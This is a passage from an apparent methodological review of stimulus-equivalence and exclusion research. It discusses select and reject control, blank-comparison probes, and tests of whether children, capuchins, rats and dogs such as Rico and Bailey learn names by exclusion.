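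*Children's emergent relations of equivalence* reports similar evidence from three experiments, each with eight preschool children. It concludes that children need experience of both select and reject control to show equivalence. Exclusion helped them to form or extend classes only after they had learned two classes with at least two items each.

There is good evidence that contrast between classes helps people form them, but little evidence that pseudoequivalence is a separate process. Under Sidman and Tailby's definition, a person who fails reflexivity has not shown equivalence, so we don't need a new term for the three select-only students who failed it. The three who passed everything are better test cases. If a new function taught to A1 spread to B1 and C1 after standard training but not after select-only training, despite equal scores on the choice tests, the two groups would differ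 in more than how they treat odd items.

### Telling a lost shortcut from lost information

Suppose learners pass after standard training and fail after select-only training. There are at least three possible explanations:

- **Lost shortcut.** The learners had been passing by remembering wrong pairs, which the dummies removed.
- **Lost contrast.** The learners need some wrong pairs to recognise the classes as separate.
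- **Ignored samples.** The dummies allowed the learners to finish training without learning the right pairs.

A designer can distinguish these by adding conditions on which they predict different results:

| Added condition | Lost shortcut | Lost contrast | Ignored samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| After dummy training, a check on the taught pairs with real options (A1 with B1, B2 and B3) | pass | pass | fail |
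| Standard or semi-standard training with wrong pairs that don't help on the test | fail | pass | pass |
| Training with wrong pairs that give away the test answers | pass | pass | pass |
| Pairing-only training | fail | fail | pass |

The check comes before the equivalence test. Its row shows the predicted performance on the taught pairs, and the other rows show it for the untaught relations. The third condition can't separate the explanations by itself, but comparing it with the second helps. A learner who passes only when training gives away the answers was probably using the shortcut. Carrillo and colleagues' feedforward network behaved this way after many-to-one training, passing transitivity with biased options but not with standard ones.

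The second condition rules out a lost shortcut as the explanation for the students' failures with dummies. Three quarters of the students formed classes after standard training and almost half after semi-standard training, with wrong pairs that could not help on the test. Ignored samples probably explain some of the failures with dummies, but not those of the 11 students who had passed the strict check. Lost contrast would explain those failures, but it also predicts that people will fail after pairing-only training, and they usually pass. A single experiment could resolve this conflict by giving pairing-only, select-only and standard training with the same items and including the strict check in each condition.

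A designer who wants to keep the contrast between classes should leave in wrong options from other classes, chosen so that a learner who relies on elimination scores only at chance. Dummy stimuli are more useful as an added comparison than as the only form of training.

### Choosing and scheduling dummies

Making the same dummies right on some trials and wrong on others works better than rotating many dummies. Rotation makes the dummies harder to memorise, but a learner can still notice which items are ever correct. In detached training, when the sample is A1, a dummy is wrong beside B1 and right beside B2, and the reverse holds when the sample is A2. A learner therefore can't work out the right choice on a dummy trial without using the sample.

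A dummy that always appears with the same sample may become linked to it. Plazas and Peña cite a study by Minster and colleagues (2011) in which each class had its own wrong options. After long training, four of the five participants treated a class's wrong options as equivalent to its members. Each dummy should therefore appear equally often with every class.

**Standard trials may be too few or not scored separately.** Carrigan and Sidman's procedure includes some standard trials so that the correct choice depends on the sample. But a learner may meet an overall training criterion without mastering these trials. In Plazas's last select-only phase with feedback, students needed 30 correct answers in 32 trials. If eight of those trials were standard, a student who avoided the dummies and guessed on the rest would have to guess at least six of the eight correctly, which happens about 14 per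 cent of the time in each block. Plazas reduced this risk by also requiring an error-free block without feedback. A separate pass mark for the standard trials would address it more directly.

The standard trials also teach learners which pairs are wrong, which select-only training is meant to prevent. If this is unacceptable, a designer can leave those trials out of training and run the strict check afterwards, without feedback, to find the learners who ignored the samples.

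**Unequal exposure.** In Plazas's second experiment, each phase that taught a single relation had six dummies but nine dummy trials per block, so some dummies appeared more often than others. The imbalance could be larger for students who repeated a phase. The number of dummy trials in a block should be a multiple of the number of dummies.

Real items can also differ in how often they are right or wrong. In the semi-standard trials of the 72-student study, the only wrong B options were B1 and B2, so B3 was correct whenever it appeared and students could learn to pick it without looking at the sample. The same was true of C3 in the groups that had C items as options. This may help explain why only 8 of 24 students formed classes with these trials, compared with 22 of 40 in the other two studies, where each item was wrong as often as the others in its set. The last step of the audit in the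 previous section would reveal the problem, because it counts how often each item is right and wrong.

Plazas always taught a select relation before the matching reject relation, which may have favoured selecting, so he recommends balancing the order. A reviewer noticed that A1 looked like one of the dummies, which could have caused errors on select trials and correct answers on reject trials. Varying the shapes' roles across participants would keep such a resemblance from favouring one condition.

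With eight people per group, even a difference of eight passes to four would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level on Fisher's exact test. Detached training produced fewer passes than standard training in Plazas's 2024 study and more in the 2025 study, so it is still uncertain which works better. Small groups are enough to detect a gap as wide as 75 per cent against 10 per cent, but a researcher would need nearly 60 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a gap between pass rates of 75 and 50 per cent.

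## Adding probe trials that show whether the learner selects or rejects

Training that favours selecting or rejecting does not guarantee that a learner will choose that way. To find out how a particular learner chooses, a designer can add probe trials, which are occasional trials that change one option and leave the rest of the task unchanged.

### Replacing one option with a new item

The oldest kind of probe replaces one comparison with an unfamiliar item. Suppose a learner has been picking B1 over B2 after A1. On a select probe, a new item replaces B2, and a learner who still picks B1 seems to know that B1 is right. On a reject probe, a new item replaces B1, and a learner who picks the new item seems to know that B2 is wrong.

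In *Inferindo a Ocorrência dos Controles por Seleção e por Rejeição em Tarefas*, Perez and Tomanari (2013) describe a 1982 study in which Stromer and Osborne used both probes with four residents of a psychiatric hospital. The residents learned to match abstract figures and took a symmetry test before the probes. They almost never picked a new item that replaced the wrong comparison, but consistently picked one that replaced the correct comparison. For the same pairs, they had apparently learned both to select the correct comparison and to reject the wrong one.

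One fault of these probes is that learners may respond to an item's newness. Perez and Tomanari report that animals tend to avoid new items, whereas Wolff and colleagues describe a common tendency to approach them. A learner drawn to new items will pick the new item on both probes, which looks like reject control, and a learner who avoids them will pick the familiar item on both, which looks like select control. A designer who uses only one of the two probes can't detect either habit. Showing people the items beforehand helps a little, but a picture they have already seen can still seem new among these options.

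Even a learner who passes both probes may not have learned to reject. In a 2014 study by de Souza and Schmidt, rats learned that a triangle was correct and a vertical line was wrong. Five of the six rats then picked a new figure over the line, and they nearly always picked the triangle over a new figure. Wolff and colleagues point out that the rats could have made these choices without learning anything about the line, if they liked new figures but liked the triangle more.

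Tomonaga (1993) used new-item tests with a chimpanzee, and Schenk, Keenan and colleagues (2021) cite his work in *Children's emergent relations of equivalence using stimuli with opposite verbal labels* as evidence that chimpanzees respond by exclusion. Picking a new item over a known wrong option is better evidence of rejection if the animal usually avoids new things than if it likes them.

The other fault is that a learner can acquire the relation during the probe meant to detect it. Carrigan and Sidman asked what a learner who only rejects would do on a select probe, where B2 is missing. The learner might waver between B1 and the new item, which would correctly show that it had not learned to select. But it has also learned in training that every sample has one right answer, so it might start picking B1 every time. The designer would then record select control that did not exist during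 training.

Perez and Tomanari note that this problem arises only when the probe removes the item that controlled the choice. A learner who rejects B2 still sees B2 on a reject probe. For select probes, the designer can look at the first one with each taught pair, before the learner has settled on an answer. With eight taught pairs, a learner who guessed on each first probe would get all eight right 1 time in 256.

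### Training a blank comparison

McIlvane and colleagues developed the blank comparison in the 1980s to avoid the effects of novelty, so the learner becomes thoroughly familiar with it before any probes begin. In their 1987 paper, *Controlling relations in conditional discrimination and matching by exclusion*, adults saw a sample numeral, one comparison numeral and three equal signs, and typed their answers. They had to pick the comparison if it was identical to the sample and the equal signs if it was not. The researchers then used this format to show that people could match nonsense syllables by either selecting or rejecting.

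Young children need a more gradual introduction. Costa, McIlvane and colleagues (2001), in *Emergent Word-Object Mapping by Children*, trained children in four stages:

1. The children matched the Portuguese words for dog, house and tree to three pictures until they got 15 trials in a row right.
2. Over 16 steps, a grey square covered more and more of one picture on each trial. It covered the correct picture on half the trials and a wrong one on the other half. When a child correctly touched a picture or a square, the square disappeared.
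3. The square came to hide one picture completely. The children had to pick whichever visible picture matched the word, or the square if neither did.
4. The researchers cut the rewards to about one for every two correct choices, in preparation for the unrewarded probes.

By the end of this training, the blank is familiar and has been right as often as wrong. A child who always picks it will get the reject probes right and the select probes wrong, and a child who always avoids it will do the reverse, so neither habit can pass both types of probe.

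Costa and colleagues used the blank to separate two explanations of how children respond to new words. On one probe, the children heard "Pafe" and saw a known picture, an unknown picture and the blank. Eliminating the known picture still left two options, so a child who picked the unknown picture had linked the new word to it directly. On another probe, they heard "Xede" and saw two known pictures and the blank. A child who picked the blank had rejected both known pictures. The 52 children, aged 3 to 13, showed both kinds of response, as eight children had in the earlier *Blank Comparison Analysis of Emergent Symbolic Mapping by Young Children*. The tendency to link new words with unknown pictures seemed to weaken with age.

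A learner can pass a reject probe without having learned which comparison is wrong, because blank training also teaches learners to pick the blank when nothing matches. For example, a learner who knows only that B1 goes with A1 will find no match when A1 appears with B2 and the blank. It will correctly pick the blank, but it may never have learned that B2 is wrong.

McIlvane and colleagues found that this kind of response is hard to change. When adults saw a new sample with a familiar comparison and the equal signs, they typically picked the equal signs. They usually still did so when training had matched the familiar comparisons to as many as four samples. Punishing the choice changed it, but the change spread to other items only when the researchers had punished the choice with more than one comparison.

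A designer can test for the default by pairing the blank with a familiar item that has never appeared with A1 and has no partner of its own. A learner following the default will pick the blank as reliably as when the other option is B2, while one who picks the blank only because B2 is wrong should pick it less reliably.

### A symmetry pass that came from exclusion

The blank is most useful when it appears in the untaught relation itself. Brino, Campos and colleagues (2014) used it this way in *Blank-comparison matching-to-sample reveals a false positive symmetry test* with Raul, an adult capuchin. Raul had already learned four pairs, A1-B1 to A4-B4, in both directions. The researchers then taught him A5-B5 in that direction only and tested whether he would pick A5 after B5. He made almost no errors in three sessions of eight symmetry trials each.

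Brino and colleagues then replaced some of the options with a blank white square or a new item. Raul still picked A5 when the wrong options were A1, A2 or the new item, but he picked the blank whenever it was available. He had apparently passed the symmetry test by ruling out A1 and A2, which he knew as the partners of B1 and B2. The researchers write that they would have reported symmetry in a capuchin if they had stopped after the first test.

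On trials with taught relations in which the blank replaced a wrong option, Raul picked the correct item all 15 times, so he did not simply like the blank. A designer who relied on the new-item probes would have wrongly taken his choice of A5 over a new item as a sign of select control. A5 was familiar to him, and choosing it had earned him food during the symmetry test.

The earlier audit of wrong options would have missed this problem because it checks whether training has marked an option as wrong with the current sample, and Raul had no such training with B5. He could exclude A1 and A2 because each already belonged to another B item. A designer can prevent this by teaching two new pairs, A5-B5 and A6-B6, in one direction only, and then offering A5 and A6 together after B5 and after B6. Neither option is already known as the answer to a B sample, so the learner cannot rule it out for that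 reason.

Probes with animals are difficult to run without rewards, because accuracy may fall when the food stops. In *Uso do procedimento de máscara para verificar relações de controle de estímulos*, Cruz, Picanço and Barros (2010) rewarded two capuchins for correct choices on probes. They therefore gave special weight to the first probe of each kind. To pass, a monkey had to get that one right and at least two of the next three. A monkey guessing among three options would pass about 9 per cent of the time, so a single pass is fairly weak evidence.

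One monkey showed both selecting and rejecting with every tested pair. The other did so with most pairs but seemed only to reject with A1. On one kind of select probe for A1, it picked the correct item twice and then the blank twice. Choosing the blank earned rewards on other trials in the same session, so the later errors may reflect what the monkey learned during the probes. *Effective use of the blank comparison procedure in simple discrimination by infant capuchin monkeys* (Jiménez, Brino and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to infant capuchins.

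### Rats choosing between odours

Wolff and colleagues taught four rats the blank comparison with odours. In the main task, the rats chose an odour by removing a scented lid from a cup of sand. The correct odour was new that day, and the wrong one had already appeared. A rat could therefore succeed by recognising the new odour and selecting it, or by remembering the old one and rejecting it. This task does not test equivalence, but its correct choices are hard to interpret for the same reason.

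Earlier studies of the task recorded which lids the rats sniffed. Rats often sniffed an old odour and moved on, but they almost always removed the lid as soon as they reached a new odour. This suggested select control, but it could not show whether the rats had also learned to reject old odours.

The rats first learned a simple discrimination in which one odour, such as sassafras, was always right and another, such as carob, was always wrong. The researchers then added a blank odour, such as basil, which was wrong beside sassafras (select trials) and right beside carob (reject trials). The first rat made little progress when the two kinds of trial were mixed and rarely went near the blank, so the researchers switched to blocks of 20 select trials followed by 10 reject trials, and began mixing them once the rats were accurate. The rats took between 18 and 41 sessions to learn the task, and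 all scored above 85 per cent over the last five.

Each rat then did 25 sessions of the main task with the blank included. Each session began with six familiar blank trials, and the rat had to get five of them right before the probes started. On the two select probes in each session, the blank appeared with a new odour. On the six reject probes, it appeared with an odour that was now wrong, whether it had been correct or wrong earlier in the session. Each rat completed 50 select probes, 150 reject probes and 425 ordinary trials.

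| Rat | Select probes correct | Reject probes correct | Reject probes with a return visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| B14 | above 80% | above 80% | 45% |
| B15 | above 80% | above 80% | 64% |
| A13 | above 90% | close to 80% | 65% |
| B13 | well above his reject score | just over 60% | 39% |

All of these accuracies were above chance, but B13's score on the reject probes shows only a weak effect. A rat would score 60 per cent if it recognised the old odour as wrong on one trial in five and guessed on the rest.

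On a return visit, the rat sniffed the blank, went to the other cup and then came back to remove the blank's lid. Rats never did this on select probes, and on ordinary trials only A13 did, on fewer than 1 per cent of them. Wolff and colleagues attribute return visits to the blank being ambiguous, because a rat that reached it first could not know whether the blank was correct without smelling the other lid. If the other odour was new, the rat removed that lid and the trial ended, but if it was old, the rat had to go back. A rat that reached the blank first on about half the trials would therefore make return visits on about half the reject probes, which is roughly what the researchers saw.

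Novelty cannot explain success on the reject probes, because both odours had already appeared that day. The blank had usually appeared more often, so a rat that preferred the less familiar odour would usually have chosen wrongly. The blank was correct on three quarters of the probes, but Wolff and colleagues ruled out a general bias towards it because the rats avoided it on select probes.

The researchers put no food under the lids on the blank probes, so that a rat could not find the pellet by smell, and delivered the pellet through a long straw after a correct choice. They used fresh cups on these trials and used each lid only once per session so that a rat could not follow its own scent. They drew the old odour from the previous five ordinary trials to keep the demands on memory similar.

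The rats may still have followed the default rule, looking for a new odour and picking the blank if they found none, without having learned to reject any particular odour. They may also have learned from the rewards during the probes, since the accuracies cover all 25 sessions. Still, the rats clearly used the other odour to decide whether to pick the blank.

### Recording what the learner looked at

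Probes change the trial, but eye tracking can follow the learner's choices during ordinary training. Perez and Tomanari describe Magnusson's 2002 eye-movement recordings of adults whose training favoured selecting with some items and rejecting with others. In the reject phase, when the participant with the clearest pattern looked at the wrong comparison first, they chose the correct one without looking at it on 74 per cent of trials. In the select phase, the same participant looked at the correct comparison and then chose it on 89 per cent of trials.

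A designer can also cover the items and let people open them one at a time. In a 2009 study by Hamasaki, adults clicked a button to see the sample or a comparison for a fraction of a second. With three options, the signs of each kind of control are:

- **Selecting:** the person opens only the correct comparison and chooses it.
- **Rejecting:** the person opens both wrong comparisons and chooses the correct one unseen.

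All three participants formed the planned classes. One showed only the pattern for selecting, and the other two showed both patterns on different trials.

An option that the learner did not see cannot have governed the choice on that trial. If the learner saw every option, a record of what they looked at does not show which one governed the choice. Covering the options makes this record clearer, but requiring people to open certain ones can also change how they choose, as in Perez's experiment. Grisante and colleagues (2024) also required adults to uncover items, and their participants formed classes whether they chose by selection or by rejection. A record of rejection therefore does not justify predicting that the person will fail.

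Looking time is a less reliable measure. In *Effects of Select and Reject Controls on Eye Movements*, four adults changed where they looked depending on whether training favoured selecting or rejecting. But *Patterns of eye movement in matching-to-sample tasks* found that looking time was unrelated to select or reject control. Students looked longer at correct comparisons than at wrong ones regardless of their probe results.

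Item size may explain part of this disagreement. Magnusson and Perez used small items to make people look straight at them, because people can recognise larger ones from the corner of the eye. Pergher and colleagues (2025), in *Eye movements along the establishment of functional stimuli classes*, found that adults' gaze shifted when the correct and wrong items swapped roles. Their task was a simple discrimination, so the result shows that gaze can follow an item's role, but it doesn't show whether a person is using the relation between a sample and a comparison.

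### Whether learners who both select and reject do better

How people make a choice can influence what they learn. Kato, de Rose and Faleiros (2008), in *Topography of Responses in Conditional Discrimination Influences Formation of Equivalence Classes*, taught 32 students a chain of five relations. Some students chose an item by moving a cursor onto it with a mouse, and others pressed a key for its location. More students formed equivalence classes with the mouse. Probes in a second experiment showed that using the mouse made students more likely to learn the correct pairs.

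*Indução de controles por seleção e por rejeição em tarefas de emparelhamento* (Perez and Tomanari, 2014) gives a plausible reason. People have to look towards an item to move the cursor onto it, but they can press a key for the other location after looking only at the wrong item. However, the keys did not reliably produce reject control. A replication by Huziwara found no difference in control between the two devices, although people looked at the items for longer when they used the mouse. Asking people to touch or click the item itself is still a simple precaution.

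According to Perez and Tomanari, Kato and colleagues' study is among those in which the people who did best on equivalence tests showed signs of both selecting and rejecting. Similarly, pigeons trained on identity matching usually learned about the correct comparison but not the wrong one, and failed when the items were new. Pigeons trained to use both comparisons showed some evidence of matching new items.

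Researchers have also built the blank into training, so that learners must deal with correct and wrong options separately. Four children aged seven to ten learned AB, BC and CD with two classes. The blank covered the correct option on half the trials and the wrong option on the rest, and all four children formed classes immediately. The researchers then taught the children new items the same way, except that the blank always covered the correct option on BC trials. Two of the four still formed classes. With only two C items, a child who knew that C2 was wrong after B1 could work out that C1 was right.

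A replication removed this clue by using three classes and always showing the same wrong C item with each B item, so ruling out the wrong item still left two possible partners. After training with both kinds of trial, two of the four children clearly formed classes, and the other two improved across the tests. After training that hid the correct C items, none formed classes, and all but one of the scores were below 40 per cent (chance was 50). The comparison was slightly uneven, because two children repeated tests in the first condition and none did in the second.

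These experiments show that children have trouble forming classes when they cannot find out which items go together. Neither experiment included training that hid the wrong options throughout, so the results do not show that learning both relations works better than learning only the correct pairs.

Learners can also pass equivalence tests and still give inconsistent results on probes for selecting and rejecting. Grisante, de Rose and McIlvane (2014), in *Controlling Relations in Stimulus Equivalence Classes*, tested preschoolers and people with Down syndrome. Every participant passed the equivalence tests, but results on the first probes varied. The results became more consistent after the researchers added another set of items. Either the first probes missed relations the participants had already learned, or the participants did not need consistent control of both kinds to pass.

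### Reading the four possible results

A designer should interpret the probes separately for each taught pair, because a learner may select with one pair and reject with another. Eight select probes and eight reject probes per pair are enough for a useful check. With a pass mark of seven out of eight on each kind, a guesser passes both about 0.1 per cent of the time. For the pair A1-B1, with B2 as the wrong option, the four results are:

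| B1 beside the blank | B2 beside the blank | Conclusion about the taught pair |
|---|---|---|
| pass | about 50% | The learner selects B1 and shows no sign of rejecting B2. |
| about 50% | pass | The learner rejects B2 and shows no sign of selecting B1. |
| pass | pass | The learner can handle either option without the other. |
| about 50% | about 50% | The probes do not identify what controls the choice. |

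A learner who **passes only the select probes** knows the correct pair. If the result is the same for the other taught pairs, the learner probably didn't pass the equivalence test by remembering wrong pairs. Plazas and colleagues might still call that success pseudoequivalence, but the probes show only how the learner handles the taught pairs.

If a learner passes only the reject probes, its perfect training record does not show that it knows A1-B1. A learner that rejects with every pair but still passes reflexivity and one-node trials may have reasoned in terms of two teams or found another way to exclude the wrong options. The designer should then use the blank in trials that test the untaught relation, as Brino and colleagues did with Raul.

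A learner that passes both probes may have learned both relations, or may have learned one and be following a default for the blank. Even if it knows both, the probes don't show which one it uses when B1 and B2 appear together. This result is compatible with either equivalence or elimination, so the designer still needs wrong options that a learner can't rule out from training.

A learner that **passes neither probe** may not understand the blank. The designer can check this by using the blank with items the learner already knows well. If the learner passes that check and still gets the ordinary A1 trials right, it may have learned the display as a whole and need to see B1 and B2 together. An equivalence test would be hard to interpret until the learner has had more training on the pair.

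A score near zero on the select probes means the learner keeps picking the blank. If this also happens with pairs the learner knows well, the learner probably just prefers the blank. If it happens only with an untaught relation, as with Raul, the learner is probably treating the blank as "none of these".

The order of testing also matters. Probes given before the equivalence test may teach the learner something that helps on it, and probes given afterwards may detect relations the learner worked out during the test. With enough participants, a designer can give half of them the probes first and the other half the probes last, without feedback in either case. If the two halves differ on the equivalence test, the probes probably influenced the scores.

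## Checking whether a choice by elimination left anything learned

A learner can find the right answer by ruling out the others and remember nothing afterwards. Suppose a child who knows the words "cat" and "house" hears "Mido" and sees a cat, a house and an unfamiliar figure. The child picks the figure because the other two already have names. This is responding by exclusion. It counts as learning by exclusion only if the child can later match "Mido" to the figure when the child can't rule out the other options.

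Researchers who study early vocabulary use the term fast mapping for a first, quick link between a new word and its meaning, and some have taken correct choices like this one as evidence of it. A learner can, however, choose correctly by exclusion without learning the link. The designer of an equivalence test has the same problem when a learner passes an untaught relation by exclusion, as the capuchin Raul did. The blank comparison showed how Raul was choosing, but not whether he had learned anything from those choices.

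### Children who choose correctly and then forget

Dixon (1977), in *The Nature of Control by Spoken Words over Visual Stimulus Selection*, taught eight adolescents with intellectual disabilities to pick one picture when they heard a particular word. The wrong choice was always one of two other pictures. When they heard an unfamiliar word, all eight switched to the picture that had been wrong until then. Dixon suspected they were only avoiding the trained picture, so she showed the other two pictures together and tried the unfamiliar words again. For seven of the eight, the words no longer influenced the choice.

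Two-year-olds do much the same with new names. In *Fast mapping but poor retention by 24-month-old infants*, Horst and Samuelson (2008) showed infants two familiar objects and a new one, and asked for the new one by an unfamiliar name. Five minutes later, they asked for it again, this time showing it with another object the infant had picked by exclusion and one the infant had seen but never heard named. These three objects were about equally familiar. Kucker and Samuelson (2010) report in *Object and Word Familiarization Differentially Boost Retention in Fast-Mapping* that the infants picked the right new object 69 per cent of the time at first, but did no better than chance after the delay. In a shorter version, 12 of 20 infants chose correctly at first, and only 3 of those 12 did so after the delay. When the experimenter also named the objects directly, infants retained the first four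 names.

Kucker and Samuelson found that choosing well and remembering well need not go together. They let some infants handle the new objects before the task and let others hear the new words:

| Experience before the task | Chose the new object correctly | Of those, correct after five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Handled the objects | 13 of 19 | 10 of 13 |
| Heard the words | 18 of 20 | 6 of 18 |
| Neither | 18 of 20 | 8 of 18 |

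The group with the lowest score on the first choice had the highest score on the second. However, the delayed test showed the target with two objects that nobody had asked the infants to pick. An infant could have passed by remembering which object it had picked earlier, without remembering the object's name, and handling the objects may have helped infants remember their earlier picks.

Wilkinson, Ross and Diamond (2003), in *Fast mapping of multiple words*, closed this gap in a study of 58 children aged about three. Griebel and Oller (2012), in *Vocabulary Learning in a Yorkshire Terrier*, describe one condition of the study, in which the children met two new words on separate trials, each time with one new object and three known ones. The final test included both new objects among the options. Fewer than half of the children got all four trials right, although they had all chosen accurately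 by exclusion beforehand. Even that proportion may overstate how many had learned the words, since a child who guessed which word went with which object and kept to that guess would have passed half the time.

Older learners can do much better. *Learning by exclusion in individuals with autism and Down syndrome* reports on 14 people aged 5 to 46 who were each taught four invented names. Each name appeared in two exclusion trials, with praise for correct choices, and then in four unrewarded tests. Anyone who failed a test repeated the cycle, up to ten times. Thirteen people chose by exclusion, and 11 of them learned all four names, usually after the first two trials. The other two, both adults with autism who had not had early behavioural teaching, learned none of the names after 20 trials with each.

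The four tests for "Mido" were:

1. "Mido" with its figure and two new figures.
2. "Mido" with its figure, one new figure and a blank.
3. The new word "Zafo" with the Mido figure, a familiar picture and a blank, where the blank was correct.
4. "Mido" with a familiar picture, a new figure and a blank, where the blank was again correct.

A guesser would pass all four about 1 time in 81, so luck can't explain the results. But a learner could pass by remembering only that the word "Mido" and the figure had both come up before, and matching the familiar word with the familiar figure. None of the tests showed the figures for two learned names together. The naming results are more convincing, because the 11 learners correctly named 41 of their 44 figures aloud. Even so, they named each figure straight after its tests, so some could have repeated the unfamiliar word they had just been hearing. Showing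 all four figures together at the end and asking for each by name would have shown whether the learners knew which name went with which figure.

### Rico, Bailey and the problem of extended exclusion

The best-known dispute over learning by exclusion concerns Rico, a border collie who knew the names of more than 200 items. Kaminski, Call and Fischer (2004), in *Word Learning in a Domestic Dog*, placed one new item among seven familiar ones in a separate room, and Rico's owner asked for it by an unfamiliar name. Rico brought the right item in 7 of 10 sessions. The researchers later put an item he had fetched correctly among four familiar ones and four he had never seen. He chose correctly in 4 of 6 trials after ten minutes, and in 3 of 6 with another set after four weeks. They concluded that a dog could fast map.

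Rico's mistakes after four weeks were always unfamiliar items, so he was still ruling out the familiar ones. A dog that did this and guessed among the remaining five would get at least 4 out of 6 about 2 per cent of the time, and at least 3 about 10 per cent of the time. Something other than luck probably helped him on the ten-minute test, but it need not have been the name. Apart from his familiar toys, the target was the only item in the room that he had fetched before. He could have found it by what Griebel and Oller call "extended exclusion", ruling out the familiar toys and then the items he had never fetched.

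Another critic, the psychologist Paul Bloom, pointed out that Rico had shown his knowledge only by fetching. Pilley and Reid (2010) report that Markman and Abelev did not find Rico's results compelling either. Pilley and Reid trained another border collie, Chaser, to recognise over 1,000 names. Chaser could pick up, nose or paw a named object on command, which answers Bloom's point. But her tests of learning by exclusion resembled Rico's and did not rule out extended exclusion.

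Griebel and Oller tested Bailey, a 12-year-old Yorkshire terrier who knew about 120 toys. At first she brought the new toy on only 2 of 10 exclusion trials. On the failed trials that the researchers could time, she took over two minutes on average, compared with 15 seconds for familiar toys, and she sometimes picked up the new toy and dropped it. She seemed to recognise it as new and to be wary of it, so a low score on exclusion trials does not always mean that an animal can't choose by elimination.

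The researchers then introduced two toys, Triceratops and Dora the Explorer. In each of four sessions, the owner named each toy and had Bailey fetch it about five times, and then Bailey took three tests. The scores that follow from each kind of knowledge are easy to work out:

| Test | Knows only which toys she has fetched before | Knows both names | Bailey |
|---|---|---|---|
| One new toy among known toys | 100% | 100% | 8 of 11 (73%) |
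| The same toy among known toys and four never seen before | 100% | 100% | 6 of 10 (60%) |
| Triceratops and Dora the Explorer alone | 50% | 100% | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Bailey scored well above chance on the first two tests and slightly below it on the third. A dog that picked the right toy 60 per cent of the time would have less than a 1 per cent chance of scoring 16 or lower on the third test, so Bailey's knowledge of the names was very weak, if she had any. Over the following weeks, the owner gave her more than 70 more practice retrievals with each toy. She eventually got 15 of 20 two-toy requests right, so she could learn the names, but it took her far longer than we would expect from her exclusion score.

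Griebel and Oller acknowledge that Bailey's result does not prove that Rico had failed to learn. Bailey had both exclusion and direct naming before each test, so her result is also not a comparison of the two.

### Comparing exclusion with naming during play

Fugazza, Andics and colleagues (2021), in *Rapid learning of object names in dogs*, tested whether choosing a toy by elimination teaches a dog its name, using a border collie, Whisky, and a Yorkshire terrier, Vicky Nina. In one condition, the owner played with a new toy and said its name four times. In the other, the owner asked for the new toy by name four times while it lay among familiar toys. The dogs went through one of these procedures with two new toys, and two minutes later had to choose between them.

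| Dog | Exclusion trials correct | Two-toy test after exclusion | Two-toy test after play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisky | 40 of 40 | 8 of 20 | 17 of 24 |
| Vicky Nina | 21 of 40 | 12 of 20 | 15 of 20 |

Whisky's results show the gap most clearly. She made no mistakes on the exclusion trials but then chose between the same toys no better than chance. Vicky Nina's results are less clear. A dog that had learned the names well enough to be right 75 per cent of the time would still score 12 or lower out of 20 about one time in ten, and the difference between her scores of 12 and 15 could easily be due to chance.

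Fugazza and colleagues suggest that a dog on an exclusion trial attends mainly to the familiar toys, to rule them out, and so takes in little about the new one. Play may direct attention to the new toy and its name. The researchers don't treat exclusion and play as a controlled comparison, because play was also shorter, more familiar and probably less demanding. A dog that made mistakes on the exclusion trials also had fewer correct pairings to learn from, but this can't explain Whisky's failure, since she made no mistakes.

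The dogs did not retain what they learned during play. Fugazza and colleagues repeated the test after ten minutes with the pairs on which a dog had got at least three of four trials right. Whisky scored 11 of 20 and Vicky Nina 9 of 16, close to chance. If the researchers had tested only at ten minutes, they would have found no learning in either condition. Children's memory also depends on teaching. The review *Remembering New Words* describes a study in which the experimenter shook the new object, repeated its name and had three-year-olds say it. Just over 60 per cent remembered the name a month later, compared with about 10 per cent without this help.

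### Building the follow-up test

A good follow-up test offers several items that the learner has already chosen by exclusion. The items should be equally familiar and equally often rewarded, so that the learner can't choose between them by novelty or by remembering past rewards. The pair A5 and A6 suggested earlier for Raul follows the same principle.

Some researchers instead pair the chosen item with a new one. Aust and colleagues (2008), in *Inferential reasoning by exclusion in pigeons, dogs, and humans*, found that pigeons switched to the new item, while half of the dogs and almost all of the people met the study's standard for reasoning by exclusion. This comparison controls for a preference for novelty, because a learner that simply likes new things will abandon its earlier choice. It can't replace the follow-up test, since a learner can pass it by remembering which item it chose before.

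Two items are enough to expose a learner that knows no names, but they still leave room for elimination. A dog that knows only "Triceratops" can answer a request for Dora by avoiding Triceratops, and will get every trial right. In general, suppose there are n items and the learner knows m of their names, with m less than n. It answers correctly when it hears one of the m names. When it hears another, it rules out the m items it knows and guesses among the remaining n − m. If each name comes up equally often, the expected score is

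m/n + ((n − m)/n) × 1/(n − m) = (m + 1)/n.

| Names known | 2 items | 3 items | 4 items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 1 | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 75% |

With four items, a learner that knows half of the names no longer gets a perfect score, but a learner that knows all but one still does, however many items there are. To test whether it also knows the remaining name, the designer can add an item that the learner has seen equally often but never heard named, as Horst and Samuelson did. If this item has also earned as many rewards, ruling out the items whose names the learner knows leaves two possible answers.

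Suppose a designer teaches "Mido", "Pagu" and "Fani" by exclusion. The follow-up could run like this:

1. Give each name the same number of exclusion trials, mixed with requests for familiar items. A learner that always takes the new item will get the familiar requests wrong.
2. Wait at least five minutes. If the learner might forget quickly, test some names after two minutes and others after a longer delay, so that the first test doesn't provide practice for the second.
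3. Show the three figures together and ask for each name six times in a mixed order, without feedback. Include a few requests for familiar items in separate displays to check that the learner is still trying.
4. Require at least 16 correct answers out of 18. A learner who knows one name and guesses afresh between the other two figures reaches this mark only about 2 per cent of the time.
5. Repeat the procedure with new names and figures. A learner who knows one name and makes up a consistent pairing for the other two will pass one set half the time, but four sets in a row only 1 time in 16.

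Scoring each name separately will show whether the learner always picks the same item. Fugazza and colleagues also tested 20 ordinary pet dogs after play, and many had this habit. It did not raise their scores because each name came up equally often. If one toy's name had come up three times in four, a dog that always brought that toy would have scored 75 per cent.

Fugazza and colleagues rewarded correct choices on the test but gave only four trials with each pair, which limited how much the dogs could learn during the test. As with rewarded blank-comparison probes, the first trial with each name should count most.

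### When exclusion does teach a relation

People can learn from exclusion trials, particularly when they get several and are rewarded for correct choices. *Learning by exclusion in individuals with autism and Down syndrome* describes a 1981 study in which McIlvane and Stoddard used rewarded exclusion trials to teach food names to a young man with a profound intellectual disability, who learned them almost without error. In later work, eight preschool children chose correctly on every exclusion trial but needed three to ten trials before they could name the new pictures, so only the naming tests could show their learning as it happened.

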